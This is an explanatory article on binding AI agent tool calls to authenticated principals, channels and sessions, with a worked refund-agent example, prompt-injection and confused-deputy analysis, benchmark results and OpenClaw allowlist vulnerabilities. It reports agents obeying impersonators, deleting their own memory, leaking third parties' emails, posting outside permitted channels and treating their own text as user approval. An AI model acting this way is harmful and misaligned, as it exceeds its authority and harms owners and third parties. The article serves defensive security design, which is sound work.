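# Authorisation and session binding for tool-using AI agents across communication channels

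## Agents, channels, sessions and authority

An AI agent is a language model together with the software that lets it call tools and act on the results. A tool is any operation outside the model, such as looking up an order, issuing a refund or sending a message. The platform, or runtime, is the ordinary software around the model that receives messages, keeps sessions and executes tool calls. An agent may take requests from chat applications, email, web forms and other agents, and one person may have the authority to make a request when another does not. Authorisation means deciding, for each action, whether the person behind the request may have it done. Session binding is one approach, in which the platform records who is asking, over which channel, in which conversation and for what task, using authenticated facts that the model cannot change. It then checks tool calls against that record.

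In a hypothetical example, a retailer runs a support agent with three tools: `read_order` looks up an order, `issue_refund` refunds a customer, and `send_message` posts text to a conversation. Alice, a support lead, messages the agent from Slack and WhatsApp and may issue refunds. Bob, a contractor, messages it from WhatsApp and may read orders but not refund them.

### The tool-call loop

A language model only produces output. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a guide for developers building on its Claude models, states, "The model never runs anything on its own." Suppose Alice writes on Slack, "Please refund order 1042, the kettle arrived broken." The tool-use loop then runs as follows.

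1. The platform sends the model a request containing Alice's message and a list of the available tools, with a schema for the inputs of each.
2. The model returns a proposed call. According to Anthropic's *Handle tool calls*, this has an identifier, the name of a tool and an object holding the inputs. Here the name is `issue_refund` and the inputs are order 1042 and an amount.
3. The platform reads the proposal and runs the operation, using the retailer's own credentials for the payment system.
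4. The platform sends a new request with the earlier messages, the model's response and the result of the call.
5. The model either proposes another call, which takes the platform back to step 3, or returns a final answer.

The result in step 4 has its own block type, but the block is part of a user message, the same kind of message that contained Alice's words.

Siu, He and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, write the model's part of this loop as a formula:

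a_t ~ f( · | p, Tr_{t−1}, M_t )

Here a_t is the action at step t, f is the model, p is the user's prompt, Tr_{t−1} is the sequence of earlier actions and their results, and M_t is the agent's memory. The tilde means that the model samples the action, so the same inputs can produce different actions on different runs. The framework also defines an execution context, which holds everything relevant to deciding whether an action is authorised. It contains the prompt, the history, the memory, the state of outside systems, the set of currently authenticated sources and a graph of who may access what. The last two settle questions of authority, but neither is an input to f, so information about who is asking can reach the model only through the prompt, the history or the memory.

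### What reaches the model as text

The documentation of OpenClaw, agent software that runs on its owner's messaging accounts, describes how a chat message becomes a prompt. In a group, OpenClaw puts a sender label before the current message and places earlier messages under a bracketed heading that marks them as context. It can also include quoted replies, thread history and forwarded material. According to OpenClaw's *Groups*, the allowlists (the operator's lists of approved senders and groups) determine who may trigger the agent, but by default they do not filter this supplementary text. Someone who cannot trigger the agent can therefore still add text to the prompt, unless the operator restricts context to allowlisted senders.

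Documents, emails and web pages usually reach an agent as tool results. Requests can also come in less structured forms. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, gives the examples of a scanned invoice with a voice command and a long email thread forwarded with an instruction.

All this material ends up in one context. If the platform writes "Alice:" before a message, and Bob types "Alice:" in the middle of his own, both labels reach the model as the same characters. Developers train models to give some parts of the context more weight than others, but Siu and colleagues object that this training teaches a model to recognise known patterns and does not establish which input caused an action.

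The platform is better placed than the model to establish where a message came from, because it also holds the channel's delivery data, including an account identifier, a conversation identifier and a time of arrival. It doesn't have to pass this data through the model. OpenClaw separates the text meant for the model from the text it reads for commands, and strips runtime metadata from a tool result before returning the result to the model. It bases its tool policy on who sent the current message, even when other senders appear in the prompt.

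### Principals, conversations and sessions

In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, Saltzer and Schroeder (1975) defined a principal as the entity to which a computer system grants authorisations, and thus as the unit of accountability. For an agent, the principal is the person, organisation or service on whose authority an action takes place. Alice and the retailer are both principals, and the retailer can set limits that Alice cannot lift. In *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, a review of 89 sources, Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) arrange the parties in five layers: the human user, the operator who deploys the agent, the main agent, any sub-agents, and the systems behind the tools. Authority should narrow from each layer to the next. They point out that a user may ask for something the operator forbids, and that an operator may install a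 tool that a particular user has no right to use. The second case applies to Bob, who has no right to use `issue_refund`.

A channel is a means of communication such as Slack, WhatsApp or email, and a conversation is one direct message, group, room or thread within it. On Slack, for example, Alice's direct messages with the agent and the support team's room are two conversations on the same channel. A session is a period of interaction for which the platform keeps one context and one set of permissions.

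A session can contain more than one conversation. By default, OpenClaw gives each group its own session, keyed by the agent, the channel and the group's identifier, but it sends all direct chats to a single main session unless the operator configures one per sender. Sharing a session across direct chats suits an assistant with one owner, but for the retailer it would put Alice's and Bob's private messages into the same context.

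A task is a piece of work that a principal has asked for, in this example one refund. A session can include several tasks, one after another.

Authentication verifies who is making a request, while authorisation determines what that party may do. South frames authorisation as the question of whether this agent may perform this action, on behalf of this entity, at this time. Authentication must identify both the agent's software and the human user, but identifying them does not establish that the action is allowed. The platform can be certain that a message came from Bob's account and should still refuse him a refund. Similarly, Surapani and colleagues note that an agent may hold a valid token, the digital credential it presents to a service, without having the delegated authority for its request.

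### Prompt injection

Prompt injection is text that someone places where a model will read it, to steer the model's actions. A customer might write in an order's notes that the support agent must refund every order on the account. When the agent calls `read_order`, the result includes these notes, which enter the context alongside Alice's request.

Siu and colleagues define indirect prompt injection as an instruction from an unauthenticated source that leads to an action that does not serve the user's objective. Many other definitions include any instruction found in external data. Siu and colleagues think this is too broad, since a user who says "follow this recipe" wants the agent to act on the recipe's oven temperature. They define direct prompt injection as a request from an authenticated user that conflicts with higher-ranking instructions, as when a customer tells a service agent to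 ignore its rules and explain its pricing algorithm.

Siu and colleagues' general formula for a secure action conflicts with one of their own examples. In the example, a cooking assistant is ordering ingredients when it finds an instruction on the recipe page to pay with a particular card. They class this as a security violation because only the user should choose the card, even though paying serves the order. Yet their formula allows an unauthenticated source whenever the action serves the objective, so it would permit the purchase. The example seems the better guide. Sending a refund to a bank account named in a stranger's email also serves the task of making a refund, but someone without authority has chosen where the money goes.

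Surapani and colleagues treat prompt injection as a way to bypass authorisation, a problem much older than language models. In prompt injection, content from the bottom layer gains the authority of the human at the top.

### The confused deputy

*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) recounts a "nearly true story" from about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Users could run a compiler and name a file for its debugging output. The compiler also kept statistics on language use in a file in its home directory, SYSX, so staff had given it a licence to write to any file in that directory. SYSX also held the billing records. One user learned the name of the billing file and gave it as the destination for the debugging output. Because the compiler had its licence, the operating system allowed the write, and the billing information was lost.

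Hardy finds the obvious fixes inadequate. The compiler could reject any file name in SYSX, but some users might have legitimate access to that directory. It could reject the name of the billing file, but SYSX held other sensitive files, and each new one would require changing the compiler. In Hardy's view, the fundamental problem was that the compiler ran with authority from two sources, the user who invoked it and its own licence, and could not specify which one a given write relied on. Tymshare added a system call for switching between the two, but some applications soon needed more than two.

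Hardy's preferred remedy was the capability, an unforgeable reference that both identifies an object and authorises its use. A user would give the compiler a capability for the output file instead of a file name, so knowing the billing file's name would not be enough to make the compiler write to it.

A confused deputy is a program that is led to use its legitimate authority for someone who lacks that authority. The support agent is built the same way as the compiler. It uses the retailer's credentials to issue refunds, and it takes instructions from people whose own rights differ. The agent is worse off in one respect, because it has to extract everything from prose, whereas the compiler received the file name as a separate parameter.

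Siu and colleagues give the condition formally. Let R be the set of permitted pairs, so that (x, y) ∈ R means that x may access y. A confused deputy attack occurs when an action reaches a target for which

(s_user, s_target) ∉ R  and  (s_agent, s_target) ∈ R

The condition holds when the agent is allowed to access the resource but the authenticated user who started the task is not. Their example is an employee who has no right to the personnel database but asks for everyone's salaries through an agent that has this right for administrative work. If Bob asks for a refund and the agent issues it, the condition holds because R contains the pair (agent, refund system) but not (Bob, refund system).

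The test depends on s_user being correct. If the platform mistakes Bob for Alice, it will find the pair (Alice, refund system) in R, and the refund will appear authorised. R also records only that Alice may use the refund system, not which orders she may refund or how much. Siu and colleagues restrict their framework to one agent acting for one authenticated user, and leave open the case of several principals with different rights, such as Alice and Bob. South reports the same gap in practice, with no popular protocol as of October 2025 supporting agents shared by a group of people, for instance in a chat channel.

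### Complete mediation

Complete mediation, one of Saltzer and Schroeder's eight design principles, requires a system to check every access to every object for authority. They conclude that the system needs "a foolproof method of identifying the source of every request", and that designers should be suspicious of any scheme that saves time by remembering the result of an earlier check, because the permissions may have changed since. A related principle, least privilege, gives each program and user only the privileges needed for the job, which limits the damage from an error. Saltzer and Schroeder offered the principles more as warnings than as absolute rules.

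The natural place for the authorisation check in the tool-call loop is between steps 2 and 3, after the model has proposed a call and before the platform runs it. Surapani and colleagues build their review around this point and argue that the model's output should be an input to the authorisation decision, never the decision itself.

Anthropic's servers run web search and a few other tools themselves, so the developer's application ordinarily sees a call to one of these tools only after it has finished. The retailer controls such a tool mainly by choosing beforehand whether to enable it for the request. This is capability gating, which means deciding which tools an agent may see or call at all. Per-call authorisation checks the particular call and its argument values, so it requires a platform that can intervene between the proposal and the execution.

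### The binding record

To make that check, the platform needs something to compare the call with. The binding record is its stored entry of the facts about a session, and one can write it as a tuple:

B = (agent, principal, role, tenant, channel, conversation, task, permitted tools, expiry)

The tenant is the organisation whose data and users the platform keeps separate from everyone else's. The record for Alice's request could look like this.

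| Field | Value | Where the value comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | Retail support agent | The platform's configuration |
| Principal | Alice, staff number 207 | Her Slack account, matched to the staff directory |
| Role | Support lead | The staff directory |
| Tenant | The retailer | The Slack workspace, matched to the platform's configuration |
| Channel | Slack | The connection that delivered the message |
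| Conversation | Alice's direct messages with the agent | Slack's conversation identifier |
| Task | Refund order 1042 | Alice's own words |
| Permitted tools | `read_order`, `issue_refund`, `send_message` | The retailer's policy for this role and task |
| Expiry | 14:30, half an hour after the session opened | The platform's clock |

When the model proposes `issue_refund` for order 1042 at 14:05, the platform runs the call because the tool is permitted, the order is part of the task and the time is within the limit. If the note planted in an order leads the model to propose a refund for order 1043, the platform checks the order number against the record and refuses the call. A session opened for Bob would list only `read_order` and `send_message`, so nothing he wrote in his messages could make `issue_refund` available there. The proposed call doesn't need to include the requester's name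 because the platform already has it.

Surapani and colleagues recommend that an agent's identity record contain similar items: the agent instance, the operator, the authorising human or process, the available tools, the delegated scope, the period of validity and the evidence for reconstructing later actions. The tuple above adds the channel and the conversation, which matter when the same person writes from two places and when the agent must reply to one of them.

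Most of the fields come from facts that the platform can establish without consulting the model or having anyone interpret text. Some come from the platform's own configuration and clock, and others from the channel's delivery data. A directory connects an account to a person and a role. Each of these links can fail, so the strength of the record depends on how the platform makes them when the session opens.

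Surapani and colleagues observe that an instruction such as "triage these tickets" expresses a goal but does not list the permitted operations, objects, recipients and time limits in a machine-checkable form. The usual permission formats do little to fill this gap. OAuth, the common standard for granting an application limited access to a user's account, expresses permissions as scopes, and a scope such as `email.send` specifies neither the recipient nor the purpose of the message. Siu and colleagues include in their framework an ideal function that extracts the objective from a prompt. They concede that the language models that might be used to make such semantic judgments in practice may be inconsistent, especially on text written by an attacker.

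The platform can still check part of Alice's task. It can confirm that order 1042 exists, that it belongs to the retailer and that nobody has refunded it. If the model extracted the order number from her sentence, the task field holds the model's reading of what she wrote, and it deserves less trust than the field that holds her account. South contrasts free text with button clicks and form submissions, which give a clear and auditable grant of intent. If the platform shows Alice the order and the amount and records her click, it has her authority for those two values. A check on the tool call cannot confirm her statement that the kettle arrived broken.

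## What goes wrong when the model decides who is speaking

Without a binding record, the model has to work out who is asking from the text in its context, such as a name at the start of a message, a mention of an earlier agreement or the tone of a request. Misattribution means treating a message, approval or result as belonging to the wrong person, conversation, task or destination. The retailer's support agent could make this mistake in five ways.

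- Wrong speaker: Bob asks for a refund on WhatsApp, and the agent acts as if Alice had asked.
- Wrong conversation: staff in the support team's Slack room discuss a refund for order 1043, and the agent reads their messages as part of its private exchange with Alice.
- Wrong task: Alice asks only to see order 1043, but the agent carries over her earlier request and refunds it.
- Wrong destination: Alice asks for a customer's address, and the agent sends it to Bob's chat.
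- Wrongly credited approval: a note on an order claims that Alice approved the refund, and the agent proceeds as if she had.

The formal test for a confused deputy fails when the model mistakes Bob for Alice. It also misses wrong-task errors, such as when the model correctly identifies Alice, who is allowed to issue refunds, but issues one she didn't request.

### Impersonating an agent's owner

*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues) reports several of these errors in working agents. In February 2026, twenty AI researchers spent two weeks using the agents and trying to break them. Each agent ran OpenClaw on its own virtual machine, with persistent memory, an email account, a file system and a shell. Four agents, including Ash, used the open-weight model Kimi K2.5, while Doug and Mira used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. People reached the agents by email and through Discord, which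 has both shared rooms and private chats. Each agent had an owner, who configured it and held administrative control, and everyone else was a non-owner.

Ash's owner was a researcher named Chris. A non-owner repeatedly asked Ash for sensitive information about other users, and Ash refused, saying that such requests should go to Chris. The non-owner then changed their Discord display name to "Chris" and tried again in the same conversation. Changing a display name does not change the user ID behind it, so Ash noticed the mismatch and refused again.

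The non-owner, still using the name "Chris", opened a new private conversation with Ash, where Ash had no access to the earlier exchange or its warnings about this person. Ash inferred ownership mainly from the display name and the tone of the messages, and did not check further. It complied with a request to shut down the system and deleted the files that held its memory, tool configuration, character and records of past interactions. The non-owner also got Ash to change its name and reassign administrative access.

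Ash's first check had worked because Ash could compare the ID with one already in the conversation. The comparison showed that Ash had already refused this account, but not which account belonged to Chris. Shapira and colleagues propose adding the owner's permanent user ID to the agent's system instructions, so Ash's instructions presumably lacked it. Adding it would help, but the model could still fail to compare the IDs. Ordinary software can compare the ID on each incoming message with a stored one before the model reads anything, and it will get the same answer in every conversation.

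Neither method helps if someone has taken over Chris's real account. A researcher emailed the agents Doug and Mira from his own address, said he was their owner, Andy, and warned that an impostor controlled Andy's accounts. Both agents refused to believe him. They then asked for confirmation through Andy's Discord account and received a reply saying it was still Andy. Shapira and colleagues point out that this check was circular, since an impostor in control of the account would have given the same reply.

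### Obeying someone who is not the owner

An attacker did not always need to impersonate anyone. Aditya, a non-owner whose email had got lost, complained to Ash on Discord, rejected the fixes it offered, accused it of breaking privacy and said time was running out. Aditya then asked for a table of every email since the previous day, and Ash returned 124 records with senders and subjects, most of them unrelated to Aditya. When Aditya asked for the text of the messages, Ash also supplied the contents of nine unrelated emails.

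Without their owner's consent, Doug and Mira also carried out most of the file and shell operations that another non-owner requested. Identifying the speakers correctly would not have prevented any of this, because neither the model nor the platform checked whether these people were authorised to make their requests.

Shapira and colleagues looked for counterexamples rather than estimating failure rates. Several researchers failed to impersonate an owner before one attempt succeeded, and the team did not document every failed attempt. The set-up also made trouble more likely. According to OpenClaw's security advice, its agents are not meant for several users, and untrusted people should not have direct access to channels such as Discord. The researchers did not follow this advice, and they gave the agents unrestricted shells, no limits on tool use and permission to rewrite their own instructions.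 The study is good evidence that such failures can happen, but the retailer cannot use it to estimate how often to expect them or how much the recommended settings would have helped.

### Errors without an attacker

Some misattributions in the study happened without anyone deceiving the agent. During a test of whether agents would fall into endless loops, an agent named Flux saw its own Discord messages, labelled with its own user ID, and thought they came from a second copy of itself. It began posting its source code publicly to compare with the other copy's, and took about six minutes to resolve the confusion. The ID was accurate, so a model can misinterpret identity data even when the data is correct. In another case, Ash said it would reply only by email but posted the reply in a public Discord room, which revealed that someone had entrusted it with a secret.

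OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model that posted its results to a public GitHub repository although its instructions allowed only Slack.

The evidence on wrongly attributed approvals is more anecdotal. In *The worst bug I’ve seen so far in Claude Code*, Dwyer recounts asking Anthropic's coding agent to preview an article and list its five worst errors. The model listed them, wrote that they were all intentional, added "Please deploy" and published the draft. When Dwyer questioned this, its reply attributed the message to him. His later post, *Claude mixes up who said what* (2026), collects similar reports from other users. In one, the model wrote a question about whether to commit its progress, then treated that question as the user's approval.

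Dwyer suspected that the software around the model was labelling the model's words as the user's. Other people reported the same behaviour with different models and interfaces, often in very long conversations, so the cause remains uncertain. The retailer can use the same remedy whatever the cause. If a refund requires a click that the platform has received from Alice's account, text the model generated cannot count as her approval.

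### Training models to rank instructions

The main remedy on the model's side is the instruction hierarchy, a ranking of instructions by the role of the message that contains them. The system message holds rules from the model's provider, the developer message holds those of the business that built the application, the user message holds the user's words, and the tool message holds the result of a tool call. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, a paper from OpenAI, rank them in that order and define how a model should combine them. Let B₀ be the set of all possible responses, and let C_i be the set of responses that satisfy the instructions of the i-th role, counting from the top. Then

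B_i = B_{i−1} ∩ C_i, if this intersection is not empty

B_i = B_{i−1}, otherwise

If the retailer's developer message limits refunds to £200 and Alice asks for £250, no response can satisfy both instructions, so the model should ignore the amount she requested.

Taken literally, this rule accepts any instruction that doesn't conflict with a higher-priority message. If Alice asks for a refund on order 1042, a planted instruction to refund order 1043 as well is compatible with her request, so the rule would allow it unless another higher-priority message ruled it out. However, Guo and colleagues describe tool messages as untrusted, and their trained model learned to ignore commands planted in them. *IH-Benchmark* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026) uses a stricter standard, under which a tool result may supply information for the user's task but has no authority to issue new instructions.

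To train a model to follow the ranking, Guo and colleagues wrote simple tasks with a high-priority rule, such as keeping a PIN secret, and a short program that checked whether a response obeyed it. A second model wrote conflicting low-priority messages, tried them on the first model and revised them according to the results. Reinforcement learning rewarded responses that obeyed the rule. A model could score well by refusing everything, so the researchers added harmless requests worded to look forbidden and counted refusals of them as failures.

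The training raised GPT-5-Mini's average score on 16 tests from 84.1% to 94.1%. Its robustness against people who adapted their attacks to its responses rose from 63.8% to 88.2%, so it still failed about one time in eight. The model did slightly worse on general chat quality and user preference. The gains are large, but the model's own developer reported them.

McCauley and colleagues at the security company HiddenLayer tested 32 model configurations on 2,323 conflicts, with five runs of each. In some conflicts, a user asked the model to break a rule in the system message. In others, the user's request was harmless and the conflicting instruction came in a tool result. For example, one simulated agent was a retail assistant, and the planted instruction was in a product description.

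The table gives the percentage of conflicts in which the model upheld the higher-ranking requirement. Overall scores ranged from 32.9% to 97.8%. The last two columns cover only instructions planted in tool results, with one column for calls to a forbidden operation and the other for calls to a permitted operation with forbidden values.

| Model | System rule against user | User's task against tool result | Forbidden operations | Forbidden values or targets |
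|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 93.1 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 79.8 | 65.9 | 85.4 | 75.6 |
| Grok 4.20, with reasoning | 92.7 | 61.2 | 46.2 | 80.1 |
| Average of all 32 | 84.6 | 69.6 | 77.7 | 76.7 |

A model can be good at resisting users and much worse at resisting tool results, as Grok was. Models obeyed system messages that prohibited every tool call in only 53.2% of tests on average. This is a reason to leave `issue_refund` out of Bob's session, as his binding record does, rather than include it and tell the model not to use it. Warnings about untrusted tool results helped some models much more than others. A detailed warning raised Kimi K2.5's score from 56.0% to 75.1%, while Qwen 3 235B stayed at about 5%.

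Claude Opus 4.6 achieved its perfect score on tool results in a fixed set of scenarios built from templates. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) offers evidence that models learn to recognise familiar attacks without tracking where text came from, an objection Siu and colleagues also raise. Ye and colleagues trained a simple classifier on a model's internal activations to detect which role the model assigned to a piece of text. The training text was identical across roles except for the role labels, so the classifier could learn only the effect of the labels.

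Ye and colleagues then applied the classifier to a short conversation about gardening. It assigned the model's reasoning to the reasoning role with an average probability of 85% with correct labels, 83% with no labels, and 85% with the whole conversation labelled as the user's, so style outweighed the label. Across 1,000 attempts to make agents leak data, the attacker succeeded in 2% of cases where the classifier found the least confusion about roles and in 70% where it found the most. The gardening result comes from one open-weight model, gpt-oss-20b, although Ye and colleagues found the same pattern in others. It gives a reason to doubt that a model which resists known injections will also resist new ones.

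### Why a role label does not identify a person

Even a model that followed the hierarchy perfectly could not use it to distinguish Alice from Bob, because both write user messages and so have the same rank. In *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents*, Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trace the problem to training data, which normally puts every human instruction under a single user role. None of the interfaces they evaluated had separate roles for separate people, so a developer serving several people has to put their names in the text of the user message.

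The same gap helps explain how an agent running Claude Opus 4.6 could obey a non-owner on Discord even though the model scored 100% on a benchmark for resisting planted instructions. The benchmark tested whether text in a tool result could override the user. A non-owner who messages the agent directly already has the user's authority, and the role label does not distinguish them from the owner.

Yang and colleagues tested 26 models on tasks with several users. In one task, the model had to choose between conflicting requests from people with different levels of authority. In another, it had to protect confidential information, such as a salary database, from people without access, some of whom falsely claimed to be authorised. The researchers gave the models accurate names and authority levels in three formats, but leading models often did not prioritise users consistently when the users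 disagreed, and privacy violations increased as conversations went on. The retailer would therefore gain only limited protection by adding a verified name and job title to each message and leaving the decision to the model.

*Harness-MU* (2026), tested on the same benchmark, instead uses ordinary code around the model to decide who is authorised, what is restricted and whose instructions come first. With four models, the system preserved privacy in every access-control attack, and accuracy in following instructions rose by up to 48.9 percentage points. The system's own designers reported these results, using a benchmark that supplies each user's identity. The results support moving these decisions out of the model once the platform knows who is speaking, but do not show whether a platform can establish that.

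### What is left for the model to judge

Rules cannot entirely replace the model's judgement, because developers cannot foresee every request. *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (2026) argues that no message is inherently data or an instruction. The same email may be information during one task and a request to share confidential details during another. A filter that removed every instruction from tool results would stop an agent from following a recipe even when its user asked it to.

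Fixed checks on single actions can also miss problems that build up over several steps. OpenAI found that a long-running model could take steps that each looked acceptable but together led to a result nobody would have approved. It then trained the model to retain its instructions over long runs and added a monitor that reviews each run as a whole and can pause it. This supports judging behaviour in context, although here a separate monitor does part of the judging.

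The agents in Agents of Chaos also made some good decisions without a specific rule. One refused to forge the sender of an email, and another refused to alter stored emails directly when a non-owner claimed that a bank account number in them was wrong. An agent rejected more than 14 attempts to gain authority through fake configuration commands and tags. But their judgement was inconsistent. The agent that refused to alter the emails had earlier refused a direct request for a Social Security number, but disclosed it when asked for the whole email.

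Gee Rittenhouse of Amazon Web Services and Eric Johnson of the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, take the opposite position in guidance for companies. "The model is never the control," they write, according to Help Net Security's *Your AI agent’s system prompt is not a security control*. They recommend limiting each data query to what the user may see and denying every tool call unless a policy engine allows it. Under this approach, Aditya could not have obtained the emails through Ash without a right to read them in an ordinary mail program.

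An operator can use both kinds of check, provided the model's judgement can only narrow what the platform allows. The platform would then run a call only if the model proposes it and the policy permits it. A model could decline a permitted refund that looked fraudulent, but a deceived model could not give Bob permission to issue one. To apply the policy, the platform would still need to verify that the request came from Bob.

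## Fixing the sender, channel and conversation when a session opens

The platform has to establish that a request came from Bob before the model reads the message. It can fill in the binding record in six steps.

1. Verify that the chat service sent the message.
2. Read the service's permanent identifiers for the sender and the conversation.
3. Check whether this sender may use the agent.
4. Work out which session the message belongs to.
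5. Look up the sender's role and load the permitted tools.
6. Call the model with the message and those tools.

Each step relies on the earlier ones. For example, an allowlist cannot keep anyone out if the sender can forge the identifier that the platform looks up.

*A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu, 2026) describes how OpenClaw handles incoming messages. Each chat service has its own adapter, a piece of code that checks the sender against an allowlist, computes a session key and then passes the message to the Gateway, OpenClaw's central process. The paper examines 470 advisories, or notices of security flaws, filed against OpenClaw between 31 January and 15 April 2026. Of these, 119 concerned incoming channel messages and 121 concerned connections to the Gateway. The counts partly reflect where researchers chose to look, but the advisories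 record in detail how each step can fail.

### Verifying that the chat service sent the message

An adapter can poll a chat service by connecting to it and asking for new messages, or the service can send them in a webhook, an HTTP request to an address that the platform has registered. Anyone who learns that address can also send requests to it, with any sender identifier they like.

A signature lets the platform reject these forgeries. In a common scheme, the chat service and the platform share a secret key k. For each message m, the service computes a short code

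t = HMAC-SHA256(k, m)

and sends t along with m. HMAC-SHA256 is a standard function whose output nobody can feasibly work out without the key. The platform computes the same function on the bytes it received and rejects the request if the result differs from t. If Bob replaced his own number with Alice's in the sender field, the code would no longer match. Many services sign a timestamp as well, so that the platform can refuse an old message that someone has copied and sent again.

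OpenClaw's adapters did not always make this check. Of the 35 channel advisories that Suwansathit and colleagues analysed in a February snapshot, ten concerned webhooks that an adapter accepted without proper verification. The affected services included Slack, Discord and Twilio, which handles calls and text messages. The code often exempted requests that came from the same machine or through a proxy. Operators commonly put a proxy in front of a server that faces the internet, so the exemption could cover all the real traffic. The Twilio exemption was an option described in its documentation as "less secure". The fixes removed such exemptions so that every request was checked.

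A valid signature does not by itself establish which of the operator's accounts a message belongs to. GitLab's advisory database describes a flaw in which several Google Chat accounts shared one webhook address. If a request passed verification for more than one account, OpenClaw chose the first match and could apply the wrong account's rules. A safer platform would refuse any request that does not match exactly one account. Corgea lists a flaw that could leave old Slack and Zalo secrets active after the operator had reloaded them, so someone holding a leaked secret might have kept access after it was replaced. A signature also cannot show whether Alice is the person using her phone.

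### Why display names make unsafe identifiers

A genuine message usually contains several facts about its sender, some of which the sender controls. Nextcloud Talk, a workplace chat service, gives each user a permanent `actor.id` and an `actor.name` that the user can change. An OpenClaw operator might put `alice` on the allowlist, meaning Alice's ID. According to Suwansathit and colleagues, the adapter compared that entry with both fields, so it also admitted anyone whose display name was "alice". A signature would not have prevented this, because the chat service was accurately reporting a name the sender had chosen.

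Telegram usernames are unsafe for granting access. Each is unique at any one time, but a user can give one up and somebody else can then claim it. If the operator listed `@alice` and Alice later dropped the name, its next holder would inherit her access. Telegram's numeric user ID stays with the account.

Thirteen of the 35 advisories had this cause, across services that included Google Chat, Discord, Matrix and iMessage. At least some of the name matching was intentional. A test for the Telegram adapter checked that an allowlisted username would work, and the fix reversed the test's expected result. The repairs to the Nextcloud and Telegram adapters mostly deleted code.

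Suwansathit and colleagues attribute the flaws to the structure of the software, in which each adapter's developer decided separately which field to trust. They argue that one shared function for identifying senders would have prevented all 13 flaws. This seems right for these cases, although a mistake in a shared function would affect every channel at once. OpenClaw's documentation now describes shared helpers for authorising senders on Discord, WhatsApp, Microsoft Teams and other channels. The same design question arises on other agent platforms such as GoClaw, whose developers have to choose the right sender field for each of its seven messaging channels, including Slack, Telegram and WhatsApp.

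### The five allowlist flaws of 2026

Comparing permanent IDs is not enough if the platform built its list of IDs from names. VPNCentral's *Five OpenClaw Flaws Let Attackers Hijack Trusted AI Agent Access*, which summarises an analysis published on InfosecWriteups, traces five flaws in OpenClaw's support for Slack, Discord, Matrix, Zalo and Microsoft Teams to this design error. At startup, the adapter looked up each readable name on the allowlist and stored the ID it found. If the wrong account matched the name, its ID went onto the list, and later checks accepted it even though they correctly compared permanent IDs.

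An earlier change to OpenClaw had left this route open. *fix(security): make allowFrom id-only by default with dangerous name opt-in* stopped adapters from matching names on incoming messages unless the operator turned on `dangerouslyAllowNameMatching`. But according to OpenClaw's Slack instructions, the adapter still resolved allowlist entries at startup.

The researchers found the five flaws with AgentGG, a scanner in which AI agents read source code, by using the earlier Telegram advisory to search for the same mistake elsewhere. VPNCentral's account is second-hand, but the individual advisories support its main point. According to OSV's *GHSA-c29c-2q9c-pc86* (2026), an entry in a public vulnerability database, the Slack allowlist could bind to display names that users can change, and OpenClaw fixed this in version 2026.5.3. The last of the five fixes, for Teams, came in version 2026.5.12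 (OSV's *CVE-2026-62224*, 2026). The two flaws have similar descriptions, but the Slack flaw has a severity score of 8.6 out of 10 and the Teams flaw only 2.3, because the Slack score is based on a serious loss of confidentiality and integrity, and the Teams score on minor losses and an extra precondition. The retailer's risk would depend mostly on what its agent can do.

The remedy is to put permanent IDs in the configuration and ignore any other entry. The retailer would enter Alice's Slack user ID, copied from her account, instead of "Alice". Existing lists need converting, and OpenClaw has a repair command for Telegram that looks up who holds each listed username and stores the numeric ID. The command still relies on names, so an operator should confirm the results with the people concerned.

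A permanent ID can still be incomplete or of the wrong kind. Matrix runs on many servers, and two servers can each have a user called `alice`, so GCVE's *GHSA-rmxw-jxxx-4cpc* (2026) advises operators to list full IDs in the form `@user:server`. NixOS's security tracker describes a flaw, fixed in version 2026.6.6, in which a WhatsApp group's ID could match a list of senders with elevated rights. A platform can avoid both problems by storing each list entry as a channel, a type (person or group) and a full identifier, and requiring all three to match.

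### Pairing and allowlists

With a reliable identifier, the platform can decide whether the sender may use the agent at all. OpenClaw's *Access control and allowlists* sets out four policies for direct messages.

| Policy | What happens to a direct message from an unknown sender |
|---|---|
| `pairing` (default) | OpenClaw replies with a code and ignores the sender until the operator approves it |
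| `allowlist` | OpenClaw blocks the message and offers no code |
| `open` | OpenClaw accepts the message, provided the operator has also put `"*"` on the allowlist |
| `disabled` | OpenClaw ignores all direct messages, including those from known senders |

When Bob first messages the retailer's agent under `pairing`, he receives a code that expires after an hour. If he gives the code to the operator and the operator approves it with a command, OpenClaw adds him to a stored allowlist for WhatsApp. OpenClaw keeps at most three pending requests per channel and does not resend the code each time Bob writes, which limits how far strangers can flood the operator with requests.

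Pairing avoids the startup problem because the account that needs approval sends the first message, so nobody has to find it by name. The operator still has to know who controls the account. If a stranger claiming to be Bob forwards a code, approving it gives the stranger access. The retailer should therefore take the code from Bob in person or through an account it has already verified.

OpenClaw uses one allowlist to determine which groups the agent accepts and another, `groupAllowFrom`, to determine who may trigger it inside them. It checks these lists before it checks whether someone mentioned the agent or replied to it, so an unlisted person cannot trigger the agent by replying. OpenClaw treats an open policy as normal for a private room whose members the operator trusts, and recommends sender lists or a mention requirement where strangers can join or post.

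An empty list can mean that nobody may use the agent or that everyone may. The US National Vulnerability Database's *CVE-2026-34506* describes a Teams flaw in OpenClaw versions before 2026.3.8. If an operator approved a room and left its sender list empty, OpenClaw let everyone in the room trigger the agent. OpenClaw's slash commands, which control the agent directly, are still effectively open to the whole channel when they inherit an empty allowlist from it. By contrast, if the operator has not configured a channel at all, OpenClaw falls back to the `allowlist` policy for groups and logs a warning. The retailer would do well to test what each empty list does before connecting a refund tool.

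### Deriving the session key

The platform then finds the right session or opens a new one. OpenClaw does this with a session key, a piece of text built from the message's identifiers. Messages with the same key go into the same session.

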